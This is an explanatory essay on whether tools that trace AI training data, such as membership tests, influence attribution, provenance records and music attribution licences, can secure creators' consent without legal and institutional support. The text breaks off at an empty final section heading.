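# Why tools that trace AI training data cannot secure consent without law and institutions

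## What consent to training means and what attribution tools can show

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, music or speech. Developers train them on enormous collections of existing work, much of it copied in bulk from the public web by automated programs. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many large image datasets consist of material scraped this way, without explicit consent or clear licensing documents. Writers, artists, publishers and performers have objected, often in court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) opens by asking whether any step in building these systems requires the copyright owners' consent or compensation.

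An attribution tool is software that links a generative model, or its output, to the model's training data. Artists sum up what they want as "compensation, control, and credit", a phrase that *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) takes up. All three seem easier to get if someone can show where a model's material came from. People disagree about how much software can help, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what happens to a picture in training and who has a say over the picture.

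### How a model learns, and why it keeps no list

The core of a model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this many millions of times.

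A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. After "There are few", training raises the probability that the model gives to "people", and so on to the end of the passage. Many image models use a method called diffusion, in which the program adds random noise to a captioned picture and has the network predict the noise. A network that does this well can start from pure noise and a caption and gradually remove the noise to produce a new picture. The makers of one such model, Stable Diffusion, told the Office that they had trained it on a filtered subset of two billion pairs of images and captions.

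This procedure keeps no record of which example changed which weight. In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Brando (2025) compares the model to a rubber sheet on which every training example exerts a small pull. Every pull contributes to the sheet's final shape, but the sheet carries no record of the individual pulls. Brando gives three causes for this "traceability gap". Training draws its examples in random batches, so the result depends on a sequence of updates that is hard to reverse. Each weight carries the combined effect of many examples. Finally, nobody has built in a component that assigns credit to individual examples.

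That last cause is a design choice, and some researchers are trying to reverse it. *DebugLM* (2026), for instance, describes a language model that learns during training to associate tags with blocks of its training data. The developer can also keep a list of its data sources outside the model, since it collected the data. But Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that the major developers keep their data sources and training processes secret, and the weights do not identify the training data by default.

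A model can contain works it was trained on even if it holds no list of them. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data; music publishers answered with 500 examples of song lyrics that a chatbot had reproduced almost word for word. The researchers A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office cites, reconcile the two positions by noting that the patterns a model learns can be very abstract, very specific, or anything in between. A pattern that is specific enough is the memorised work itself. One study found that a language model had memorised at least one per cent of a dataset of more than 200 million documents. A memorised picture can therefore reappear, unlabelled, in an output.

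More than one company may also be responsible for training a model, each at a different stage. For example, Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. A creator who wants to know whether a model learned from her work may therefore have to ask several companies.

### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents while answering a query and adds them to the model's input. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks which show won the drama prize at the 2024 Emmys. The assistant writes a search query, a search engine returns articles, and the model uses their full text to compose its answer. The articles don't change the model's weights.

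A system that fetches web pages before answering can list them, and those links record which pages it retrieved. Other systems let the model answer from its weights and then search the web for a page that supports what it wrote. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that such citations only simulate tracing, because they justify an answer that the page may have had no part in producing.

The distinction matters in court. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google, alleging that it had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and that the chatbot had reproduced them in answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise but do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, treated the two claims separately. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he found nothing to support the assumption that the articles had been used in training,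 but said the chatbot had presumably used them to answer queries. He advised the Court to reject the questions about training as inadmissible. On retrieval, the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his view that reusing press articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances.

### Whose consent

Ines Varga, a hypothetical illustrator, has 400 images online. She drew 300 for herself and shows them on her own website. She drew 60 for a children's publisher, which bought the copyright and displays them on its site. The remaining 40 are portraits of living clients, captioned with their names. She kept the copyright in these and posted them on a portfolio platform.

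Varga created all 400 pictures, but she is the rightsholder, the person or company that legally controls a work, for only 340. The publisher is the rightsholder for the other 60 and can license them to an AI developer even if she objects. The clients created none of the pictures and own no copyright, but 40 of the pictures are about them. Under data protection law, they are data subjects, meaning identified or identifiable people to whom personal data relates. Varga is also a data subject wherever her name or biography appears beside her work.

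These roles come from two bodies of law. Copyright gives control over copying and certain other uses of a work to the rightsholder, who consents by authorising a use, usually through a licence. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people, whoever owns the file. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) sets out the demanding standard for consent in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Consent requires a clear affirmative act that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", it must cover each purpose, and the person can withdraw it at any time. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data, so a developer without it may still rely on another. A licence from Varga would settle the copyright question for the 40 portraits, but not whether the developer had any legal ground for processing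 her clients' likenesses.

Even genuine consent has limits. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who allows her recordings to be used for audiobook narration. A model trained on them could also produce political endorsements or hate speech in her voice, and she could not have foreseen most of the uses her agreement made possible.

Rules about consent also differ in how they treat silence. An opt-in rule bars use of the material until the person entitled to decide agrees, while an opt-out rule allows use until that person objects. Consent under the GDPR is opt-in. The text and data mining exception in EU copyright law is opt-out, because it allows automated analysis of works the user can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. If Varga does nothing, the opt-in rule treats her as having refused, but the opt-out rule allows the analysis.

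### Four questions about one illustrator

Suppose a company releases an image model, and a user who types "a fox in a raincoat, ink and watercolour" gets a picture that Varga's friends take for hers. She now has four questions, which public argument tends to run together:

1. Did the developer use her work in training?
2. Did her work shape this picture?
3. Did the developer have permission?
4. What, if anything, does the developer owe?

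The plainest evidence that a developer used Varga's pictures would be its own records. If the developer will not release them, Varga can use a membership test, a statistical test of whether a given work was in a model's training data. Such tests rely on the fact that a model tends to make smaller errors on pictures it has trained on than on comparable pictures it has not. An expert working for Varga might compare the model's errors on her published foxes with its errors on unpublished ones from the same sketchbooks, and test whether chance could explain the difference. Shi and colleagues describe data watermarks, faint signals that an owner hides in images before posting them so that training on the images can be detected later. Varga could add these to new pictures, but they would not help with the ones already online.

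*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard membership tests confuse the presence of an exact record with the presence of near-duplicates, and concludes that a positive score is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. If fans have reposted Varga's fox, a positive score may come from their copies, and the file on her own website, with any conditions she attached to it, may never have entered the collection.

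**Influence attribution** estimates how much a given part of the training data shaped a particular output. In principle, this means comparing the output with what the model would have drawn for the same prompt if Varga's 400 images had been missing from its training. Retraining a large model for every artist would cost too much, so the methods approximate this comparison. One family, influence functions, estimates how the model's weights would shift if a single example counted for less. These methods need access to the inside of the model, as *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) notes, and their accuracy at scale is in doubt.

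A membership test cannot replace them because, as Brando points out, it does not measure the degree of influence. The developer may have used all 400 of Varga's images, which would be one in five million of the two billion training images, while the raincoated fox derives almost entirely from other people's foxes. Or the developer may never have copied any of her files, and the model learned her style from imitators.

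Source links do not help with the fox, which the model generated from its weights. They would help if a user had asked a chatbot about Varga's career and the system had fetched her website to answer. Even then, the link would show only that the model had access to the page, not how much the answer relied on it.

Provenance records are one of two kinds of tool that carry information about what people have allowed. A provenance record is attached to a file or held in a registry, and states who made the file and what uses are allowed. The best-known standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), binds this information to the file cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. The standard certifies where a picture came from but, as *Sovereign Context Protocol* points out, does not track whether an AI system later used it.

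An opt-out signal is a machine-readable statement that content may not be used for AI training. The most common form is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should not visit. Longpre and colleagues point out that whoever runs the website controls this file, while creators themselves can opt out through registries such as Spawning's Do Not Train list. Varga controls the file for 300 of her images, the publisher for 60, and the portfolio platform for the 40 portraits. She owns the copyright in those portraits but cannot set the signal for them.

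Even when a rightsholder has used every available signal to refuse training, the applicable law determines whether that objection binds the developer. In the EU, a valid reservation takes the work outside the text and data mining exception. In the United States, the outcome depends on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

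American courts have so far given no general answer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the same month, as tied to the facts before each court. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts. A membership test cannot show whether a copy was bought or pirated.

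On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court reached the opposite result on different facts. It upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, published a reading of the case by Madigan (2026) titled *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. A scan of Varga's files could not show which of these precedents a judge would find closest to her case.

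People whose work is used for training might be owed money, a credit line, deletion, or nothing. Payment could be based partly on attribution scores, but *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, states that scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

A rule for sharing has to come from somewhere else, and the choice of rule changes the payments considerably. Brando lists several possibilities, including royalties from a common pool based on what the dataset contained, and payments weighted by estimated influence. If a pool of 10 million dollars were spread evenly over two billion images, each image would earn half a cent. Varga's 400 would earn two dollars, of which 30 cents would go to her former publisher. Under the weighted rule, she might get far more if users keep asking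 for foxes in raincoats, or nothing if they don't. A tool can count her images or estimate their influence, but somebody has to decide whether to create a pool, how large to make it and which measure to use.

Her clients may not want money. A person who has withdrawn consent under the GDPR may want her portrait out of the model, but Pistilli and Trevelin argue that its influence on the weights is very hard to remove without retraining.

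What the developer owes also need not depend on what the trace shows. If the law permits the training without payment, the developer owes Varga nothing for it, even if a perfect record shows her influence on the fox. If the developer took her pictures from a pirated collection, it may owe damages for the copying even if no output resembled her work.

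## The case for relying on attribution tools

Somebody still has to find Ines Varga, ask her and pay her, whatever a court decides a developer owes her. If every rightsholder held 340 pictures, as she does, the two billion images behind Stable Diffusion would have nearly six million rightsholders. A negotiator who spent an hour on each would need about 3,000 years of full-time work. The hour spent on Varga would also cost far more than the $1.70 her pictures would earn her at half a cent each.

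People who see better tools as the main answer start from the problem of scale. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) describes the deadlock it has produced. Rightsholders want an opt-in rule to protect their control and income. Developers reply that nobody can arrange contracts and payments for billions of works, so the rule should be opt-out. That objection would be much weaker if software could clear the rights and make the payments. Balan and colleagues grant that some developers won't need such a system, because they own their data or can license a large collection in one agreement. They are concerned with works scattered across the open web, where they consider collective licensing unfeasible.

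Music offers an encouraging precedent. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) recounts how the industry built an economy on identifying who owns a song, who contributed to it and who deserves payment. YouTube's Content ID already automates part of this work by matching uploaded videos against registered recordings and letting the owners collect advertising revenue. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes an equivalent for AI-generated music, with a recurring royalty for the recordings that causally influenced each new track.

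### Content ARCs, from record to payment

ARC, which stands for authenticity, rights and compensation, is a framework that joins existing standards and services into one chain. For example, suppose Varga wants to license a new drawing of a fox.

Her drawing software first attaches a signed provenance record in the C2PA format, listing the tools she used and any earlier images she worked from. Many social platforms strip such records from uploaded files, so the design includes a second copy in a registry, under an identifier that survives the stripping. The identifier can be an invisible watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint, a short code computed from what the picture looks like. A developer that finds a copy of the fox without its record on a blog can compute the fingerprint and use it to look up Varga's record.

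The lookup fails if two different pictures have the same fingerprint. One recent international standard uses 64-bit fingerprints. Balan and colleagues estimate that in a collection of n pictures, the chance that at least two share a fingerprint is roughly 1 − e^(−n²/2⁶⁵), which reaches one half at about five billion pictures. The method also confuses pictures that differ only in small details. Fingerprints computed by neural networks perform better, but standards bodies move more slowly than the technology does.

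The next step is a licence that a program can read. C2PA records can already carry permission or refusal for AI training, separately from other uses. For finer terms, the design relies on the Open Digital Rights Language, a standard vocabulary for permissions. Varga might allow training for two years and exclude advertising. A registry would log each licence and each withdrawal, so she could change her terms after copies of the fox had spread. Balan and colleagues suggest keeping these registries on a distributed ledger, a database that many parties maintain so that none controls it. The developer's crawler could then read the terms, accept them and download the picture without anyone writing an email.

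Payment could work in two ways. A program on the ledger could send Varga a fixed sum whenever a developer downloads the fox. Or, each time the trained model produces a picture, an attribution tool could identify the training images that most influenced the picture and divide a royalty among their owners. EKILA, an earlier prototype that Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse built with others, takes the second approach. It finds the training images whose fingerprints most resemble the output and sends their owners small payments in cryptocurrency. Balan and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance does not establish influence. ProMark, which detects traces of watermarked training images in the output, comes closer to showing causal influence, but it does not yet scale to billions of images.

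Attribution also has to cost less than the picture being traced. Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, and *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing methods could cost orders of magnitude more per query. Wang and colleagues started from a slow method that makes the model unlearn the generated picture, then measures which training images the model has become worse at representing. With 100,000 training images, one query took two hours. They then trained a second network to predict the slow method's rankings, which cut the time per query to a few seconds, even for Stable Diffusion.

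This answers much of the objection about cost, but accuracy is harder to establish. On a small model, the researchers could remove the top-ranked images, retrain, and check whether the model could still produce the picture. Repeating that test on Stable Diffusion would have been too expensive, so the evidence at that scale is that the fast method agrees with the slow one.

### Dividing 100 euros by influence

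Suppose a generated song earns 100 euros, and an attribution tool gives three songwriters, Adler, Brandt and Costa, influence scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the money is split in proportion to the scores, they receive 50, 30 and 20 euros.

If each score may be wrong by up to 0.15 in either direction, Adler's true score could be anything from 0.35 to 0.65. If the true scores sum to one, the correct payment to Adler lies between 35 and 65 euros. The range is wider if the tool estimates each score separately and then rescales the three to sum to one. Adler is paid the most, 76 euros, when the tool overrates Adler and underrates the other two by the full 0.15 (0.65 / (0.65 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.76).

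| Songwriter | Score | Payment | Range if scores sum to one | Range with separate errors and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 0.5 | €50 | €35–65 | €30–76 |
| Brandt | 0.3 | €30 | €15–45 | €13–53 |
| Costa | 0.2 | €20 | €5–35 | €4–41 |

Even in the narrower case, Brandt might deserve 45 euros and Adler 35, which reverses their order. Costa's fair payment could be as little as 5 euros or as much as 35.

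A supporter of influence-weighted royalties can answer that songwriters are paid for many songs, so errors average out. If 0.15 is the standard deviation of errors that are independent from one song to the next, Adler's average payment over 10,000 songs with the same true split would fall within about 30 cents of 50 euros in 95 cases out of 100. But the errors will not cancel if the tool consistently overrates famous recordings, and Costa will be underpaid however many songs are included.

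### Choosing the sources before the song exists

Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI (2025) argue in *Attribution-by-Design* that such estimates are too uncertain to support enforceable royalties. They object that a training song can resemble an output without having shaped it. Methods that look inside the model avoid this mistake but depend on humans being able to interpret what they find, which may not be possible. The researchers instead propose settling the sources before the model generates anything.

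They do this by separating two collections that people usually treat as one. The training set is the music the model learns from. The inference set is a catalogue of songs the finished model can draw on when a user asks for a new track. A song can belong to both, one or neither.

The user first chooses one or more reference songs from the catalogue. A user who can only describe the music they want chooses from a shortlist made by a search program. The system checks whether the rightsholders allow the intended use, then feeds the chosen songs into the model, which generates a track from them. Because the operator knows which songs went in, it can pay their rightsholders and keep a log for them to check.

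Permission can be specific. In one of the paper's examples, a rightsholder lets users imitate a whole song, or a single element such as its guitar sound, but not apply that sound to their own recordings. Users may share the results only privately or non-commercially. Songs are unavailable by default, and rightsholders can withdraw permission later. If the song was never in the training set, the operator only has to remove it from the catalogue, without retraining the model.

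The log shows which songs the model received, but not how much each contributed. If a user chooses two songs and one dominates the result, the operator still needs a rule for dividing the money, such as equal shares or weights set by the user. The log can also miss the source of any feature the user leaves open, because the model may fill it in from what it learned in training unless the system selects and logs an additional reference song.

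The model must also have learned to make music from somebody's recordings. Morreale and colleagues call attribution to the training set intractable for now, and instead try to reduce the training set's role in the output. For musicians in the training set, they suggest a flat payment as an interim measure, or royalties based on existing influence estimates. They did not base their own design on such estimates because of the uncertainty, but they think the estimates might still be fairer than a flat rate.

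Other Sony researchers have worked on those estimates. ARY News' *Sony develops technology to track copyrighted music in AI songs* (2026) describes a tool that might report that a song is 30 per cent derived from the Beatles and 10 per cent from Queen. If the AI developer cooperates, Sony can examine its model directly. Otherwise the tool compares the song with music databases, which again raises the problem of resemblance. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)*, the work is exploratory and Sony has announced no commercial release.

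Universal Music Group and the audio company ElevenLabs are developing a commercial product closer to the inference-set idea. Their planned remix platform will draw only on music by Universal artists who opt in, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). It had no name or release date when they announced it in September 2026.

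### Credit through retrieval

Chatbots that search the web already keep the documents they consult separate from the data they learned from. Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan are optimistic because of this separation, and argue in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, published by Creative Commons in July 2026, that retrieval has made a useful form of credit practical. Hardinges is at Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of open licences, and Bejan is at OpenMined, which develops methods for controlled data sharing.

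Anthropic's Claude, for example, divides a fetched document into numbered chunks and can link a statement to the chunk that supports it. The company Pleias trains small open models to write an answer and its supporting quotations together. This is more flexible, but some quotations may not match the source exactly.

Hardinges and Bejan cite a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30 per cent of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution. The researchers found that the best systems could already attribute comprehensively, and concluded that the gaps came from design choices as well as technical limits. This is good evidence that developers could credit retrieved pages more often, but it provides little evidence about training data. As Hardinges and Bejan acknowledge, estimates of its influence quickly become unreliable as models grow.

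Supporters of attribution tools accept that a link to a supporting source does not prove that the source influenced the answer, but a leave-one-out test of retrieved documents takes comparatively little computing. If a chatbot has fetched ten articles, the operator can withhold one, run the same question again and compare the answers. Ten reruns cover all ten articles, with no retraining. Testing individual passages might take hundreds of reruns, so researchers use shortcuts. AttriBoT removes large blocks of text first, then examines smaller parts of the blocks that mattered. ContextCite tests random subsets of the sources and uses the results to estimate how each one affects the answer.

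Some companies already pay for retrieved material. Perplexity's Comet Plus pays participating publishers when users visit their content, an answer cites it or an AI agent acts on it. Regulators have also begun to require credit. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately. But Hardinges and Bejan call attribution "necessary but insufficient", since a credited website can still lose the visitors who funded it.

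### Attribution as a commercial service in music

Music companies are already writing attribution tools into contracts. Stim, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched a licence for AI companies in 2025. Under Stim's *License for AI services*, the AI company must use an approved attribution provider to determine which recordings and compositions influenced each output, and to what extent. The provider sends Stim reports with standard identification codes for the works. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* names the startup Sureel as the preferred provider and Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, as the first licensee. Stim deliberately began with a limited repertoire.

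The contract covers payment. In May, Stim (2026) announced a separate rule on permission, under which no work would enter its AI licences unless the creator had actively approved it. In July, its Canadian counterpart, SOCAN, signed a similar opt-in partnership with the company Musical AI, whose reports can be used to calculate royalties, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). The same month, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced a scheme that uses Sureel's tracking and that independent musicians who release through Symphonic can join.

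Some services pay contributors according to their share of the dataset instead of estimating influence. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* puts LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide in this group and contrasts them with Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse, which offer tracking within the model. Paying by share avoids the uncertainty in the 100-euro example, but contributors receive the same amount whether or not their songs shaped the output.

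These contracts show that companies will accept attribution as a basis for payment, but not that the scores are right. Neither Stim's licence terms nor Warner's announcement of its purchase of Sureel gives an error rate.

CISAC's announcement described Sureel's attribution technology as neutral and third-party. On 10 June 2026, however, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Sureel and promised that it would remain a standalone platform. The purchase complicates Sureel's position because Warner, as an owner of music, could compete for shares of the royalties that Sureel's scores help to divide.

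Lee Jong-pil, chief executive of the Korean attribution startup Neutune, considers the technical problem largely solved. He told Pyo (2026), in *Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking*, that the technology can identify source recordings and measure their contributions, but that consent and licensing remain unresolved.

### What the designs depend on

All three designs need honest developers, accurate ownership records and wide adoption, though each needs them in a different form.

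| Design | Honest developers | Accurate ownership records | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content ARCs | Developers must check the registry and obey the licences. The authors warn that compliance relies on legal remedies, not on the technology. | The person who licenses a work must own it. The authors warn that identity systems remain little used and that a cryptocurrency wallet address often serves as the identifier. | Creators, platforms and developers must use compatible systems. The authors warn that no system yet covers every phase and that field studies are lacking. |
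| Sony AI's design | The operator must log every reference song. The authors provide for logs but do not list false or missing entries among the limitations. | The catalogue must name the right owners. The authors rely on music's existing royalty system and do not list errors in it as a limitation. | A company must license a large catalogue. The authors warn that only well-funded companies may manage this. |
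| Credit through retrieval | The system must name the sources it used. The authors warn that it may draw on several and list only one. | A source must lead to its creator. The authors warn that training examples seldom carry authorship information. | Developers must build in citation. The authors warn that most systems do this less systematically than the best ones. |

Ownership is the hardest of these for software to check. Varga could sign and register the 60 pictures even though she sold their copyright to the children's publisher. The signature would be genuine and the files unaltered, but Balan and colleagues note that the C2PA format does not indicate who owns a work. A developer could then obtain a licence from her that looked valid, and every later payment would go to her instead of the publisher.

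Contributors can go unpaid even when ownership records are accurate. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that the labels had licensed recordings for AI use without paying or crediting the members who played on them. The labels have asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Planet Money, they argue that their existing labour agreement does not cover AI compensation. Even if a registry correctly listed a label as a recording's owner and sent the label every royalty, the players' share would still depend on that agreement.

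## The case that the tools need law and institutions around them

The musicians whose union is suing Universal and Warner already know who played on the recordings. They need a ruling on whether their labour agreement entitles them to a share of the AI money, and no attribution tool can give them one. The case for putting law and institutions around the tools generalises from disputes of this kind. It has five premises:

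1. Detecting that a developer used a work does not show whether the developer had permission.
2. The developer, whose conduct is in question, controls most of the evidence.
3. Adoption of the tools is voluntary unless something compels it.
4. Knowing about a use changes nothing for a rightsholder who has no remedy.
5. Somebody has to settle disputes over who owns a work and whether an attribution score is right.

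None of these premises depends on the tools being inaccurate, so if they hold, even a tool that never made a mistake would not secure anyone's consent.

### What the builders of the tools concluded

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who build attribution tools. *Time to ACCCT*, by Bennett, Collomosse and colleagues (May 2025), proposes a framework for access, control, consent, compensation and transparency. Collomosse helped develop both EKILA and Content ARCs, and his co-authors include specialists in the creative industries and a media lawyer. They examined how rightsholders could grant or refuse permission for AI training in machine-readable form, and concluded that the technologies "cannot stand alone" and will need changes in regulation and in markets.

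The researchers first interviewed eight people to build profiles of typical users. They then held a workshop with 24 companies and organisations, including rightsholder bodies, producers, distributors and AI developers. They drew 20 requirements from the discussions: 11 from creators and rightsholders, five from developers and four that everyone shared. Some of these conflict. Rightsholders wanted to decide separately about each kind of use, while developers wanted assurance that nobody would withdraw permission without notice. Software can implement either preference, but a contract or statute has to determine which one prevails.

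The framework has seven steps, and the tools for them were at very different stages.

| Step | Purpose | State of the technology in May 2025 | What the authors ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Record who made a file and whether AI training is allowed | Many programs write C2PA records, but fewer read them | Government backing for open standards |
| Identification | Keep the record linked to copies of the file | Watermarks and fingerprints work together, mostly on images | Training for creators and rightsholders |
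| Ownership | Let a developer verify who holds the rights | Trials of decentralised registries | More research, and a trial of a voluntary public database |
| Licensing | State the terms in a form programs can read | No agreed industry standard | Government backing as a standard matures |
| Contracting | Conclude agreements without human intervention | Electronic signatures and self-executing contracts exist | A bank of optional templates |
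| Attribution | Find the training data most responsible for an output | Unproven on billions of works | Research funding |
| Value creation | Reward the rightsholder | Payment systems exist, but business models are uncertain | Trials of marketplaces |

Bennett and colleagues want two institutions alongside these steps. One is an oversight body to promote good practice and enforce compliance, which could be an independent ombudsman or a public body that reports to Parliament. The other is a certification mark, or Kitemark, for developers who sign a charter on attribution, payment, open standards and disclosure. At first, the state would reward certified developers by giving government contracts only to them. Rightsholders could also open their work only to certified developers. Stronger enforcement, perhaps through the oversight body, would come later.

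Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has gaps. It covers future use, so creators whose work is already in a model must still go to court, although the charter would ask companies to make amends for past infringement. A two-year licence is hard to honour because nobody can yet reliably remove one work's influence from a trained model. The framework also works only "when good actors engage with ethical practice". Bennett and colleagues want the law to recognise the standards, so that creators can sue developers who ignore their terms. They do not propose technical locks, because hackers broke the copy protection on both DVDs and Blu-ray discs.

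Developers of a technology usually have reason to exaggerate what it can do, which makes these admissions persuasive. But several of the 12 recommendations would bring funding or official backing to the authors' own field. The workshop also missed independent online creators, as the authors acknowledge, and it tested no institution. It provides good evidence that the tools are insufficient, but much weaker evidence that adding an ombudsman and a Kitemark would be enough.

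### Permission, and whether anyone freely gave it

A membership test cannot distinguish licensed pictures from pirated ones, but in simple cases other software could plausibly check for permission by comparing the developer's training list with a register of licences. Adobe, for example, offers a tool that lets creators mark images in bulk as closed to AI training, and it does not train its own image model, Firefly, on the marked images.

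But somebody has to fill in the register correctly, and many works have no single person who can grant permission. A feature film contains its actors' likenesses, a screenwriter's dialogue and licensed music. Bennett and colleagues leave the licensing of such works to further research. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) raises a related doubt about recent agreements between record labels and AI companies. An agreement changes the relationship between the companies that sign it, but does not by itself show that the musicians consented or received fair pay.

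Even the right person's permission may mean little if she could not refuse. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 people who earn money from creative work about what they wanted from the rules on AI. Each interview lasted about an hour. Seven of the participants were artists or designers, six were writers, and seven were programmers or engineers. Twelve were employees and eight were freelancers. The researchers found them through personal contacts and on Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers.

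Almost all of the interviewees wanted to be asked before anyone trained a model on their work, with enough time and information to decide. But asking might not help one software engineer, who said his employer owned the code, so the staff could not really forbid the company to train on it. Another programmer was fairly comfortable with training because the tools were still weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they could threaten his job prospects. Permission he gave at the time of the interview would therefore not settle whether he consented to training a later, more capable system.

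All 20 wanted payment, although many employees thought their salary covered it until they left the job. They disagreed about credit. Some wanted it, while others thought it belonged to their employer or that nobody would know their name anyway. A product designer feared that far-right groups would make images with a model trained on his work, and he did not want his name associated with them.

Everyone in the study thought creative uses of AI needed better regulation, both by governments and by the companies, publishers and platforms they worked with. Most said the organisation they worked with had no AI strategy. They wanted clearer labels to separate AI-made from human-made work, and some wanted a say in how their workplace used AI.

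Kyi and colleagues recommend that employers not penalize workers who refuse consent, and that they ask again as the technology advances. They also recommend that lawmakers consider collective consent through bodies such as works councils, which represent employees in some European countries. Protecting an engineer from dismissal for refusing takes employment law, or a contract that someone is willing to enforce, and an attribution tool cannot substitute for either.

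The sample is small, with an average age under 29, and includes no musicians or actors. People with strong opinions may also have been more willing to take part. So the agreement among all 20 interviewees is weak evidence of how common these views are among creative workers. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, especially the employees' reasons for doubting that they could say no.

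### Who holds the evidence, and who adopts the tools

A developer can know which files it collected, while a rightsholder usually sees only what the model produces. Longpre and colleagues point out that the law can worsen this imbalance, because a company that describes its training data gives potential plaintiffs something to sue over and so has good reason to stay silent. They suggest that authorities consider a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to organisations that provide the necessary information.

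The premise has exceptions, since some developers document their sources and outsiders can run their own statistical tests. Sometimes even the developer lacks the evidence, because large training collections often combine hundreds of smaller datasets and lose the source information. A duty to disclose would then come too late, because the records would not exist. The rules would have to require record-keeping from the moment of collection.

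Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "no complete system for data provenance exists", only a patchwork of partial solutions. Content authenticity standards could verify an individual file's origin but provided little information about how people had combined files into datasets. Opt-out systems recorded refusals and almost nothing else. Dataset catalogues had to trade coverage against accuracy. Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing datasets and models, had vast coverage but often incorrect documentation, while the researchers' own Data Provenance Initiative was accurate but needed so much expert labour that it covered far less.

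Several of the pieces have improved since then. C2PA records can now include a preference about AI training, major platforms and camera makers have adopted the standard, and some music licences require attribution reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. But the pieces still do not form one system. In 2025 Bennett and colleagues found no agreed format for a machine-readable licence, and in October 2026 Modrzejewski and colleagues still described reporting on the training data of music generators as limited.

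The spread of C2PA is also the best counterexample to the claim that companies must be forced to adopt these tools, because companies took up the standard without waiting for a law to require it. Customers can encourage adoption too. Designers and artists in Kyi and colleagues' study said they preferred tools such as Firefly, which they understood to use licensed or public domain images, because they wanted to avoid legal and ethical problems.

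However, companies have mostly adopted the ability to write the records, and far fewer platforms read them. Incentives may explain part of the gap. A camera maker gains a selling point by writing a record, whereas a developer that reads one may have to pay for the picture or leave it out of its training data.

Leaving material out of training data, or paying for it, can be expensive. One developer told Bennett and colleagues that training a model from scratch could require hundreds of thousands of hours of video, and that the developer would need deep discounts to license that much. At a hypothetical £60 an hour, 100,000 hours would cost £6 million. A rival that took the same videos from the web would save that money, unless a court later made it pay. Developers at the workshop asked for incentives beyond "doing the right thing".

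A contract can compel developers to report attribution without a new statute. Stim's licence makes attribution reports a condition of using its music, and Stim can enforce that condition under the contract. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a developer that believes it can lawfully train without a licence has little reason to sign. Private agreements therefore still depend on a public rule about what happens to developers that don't sign.

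### What knowledge can do without a remedy

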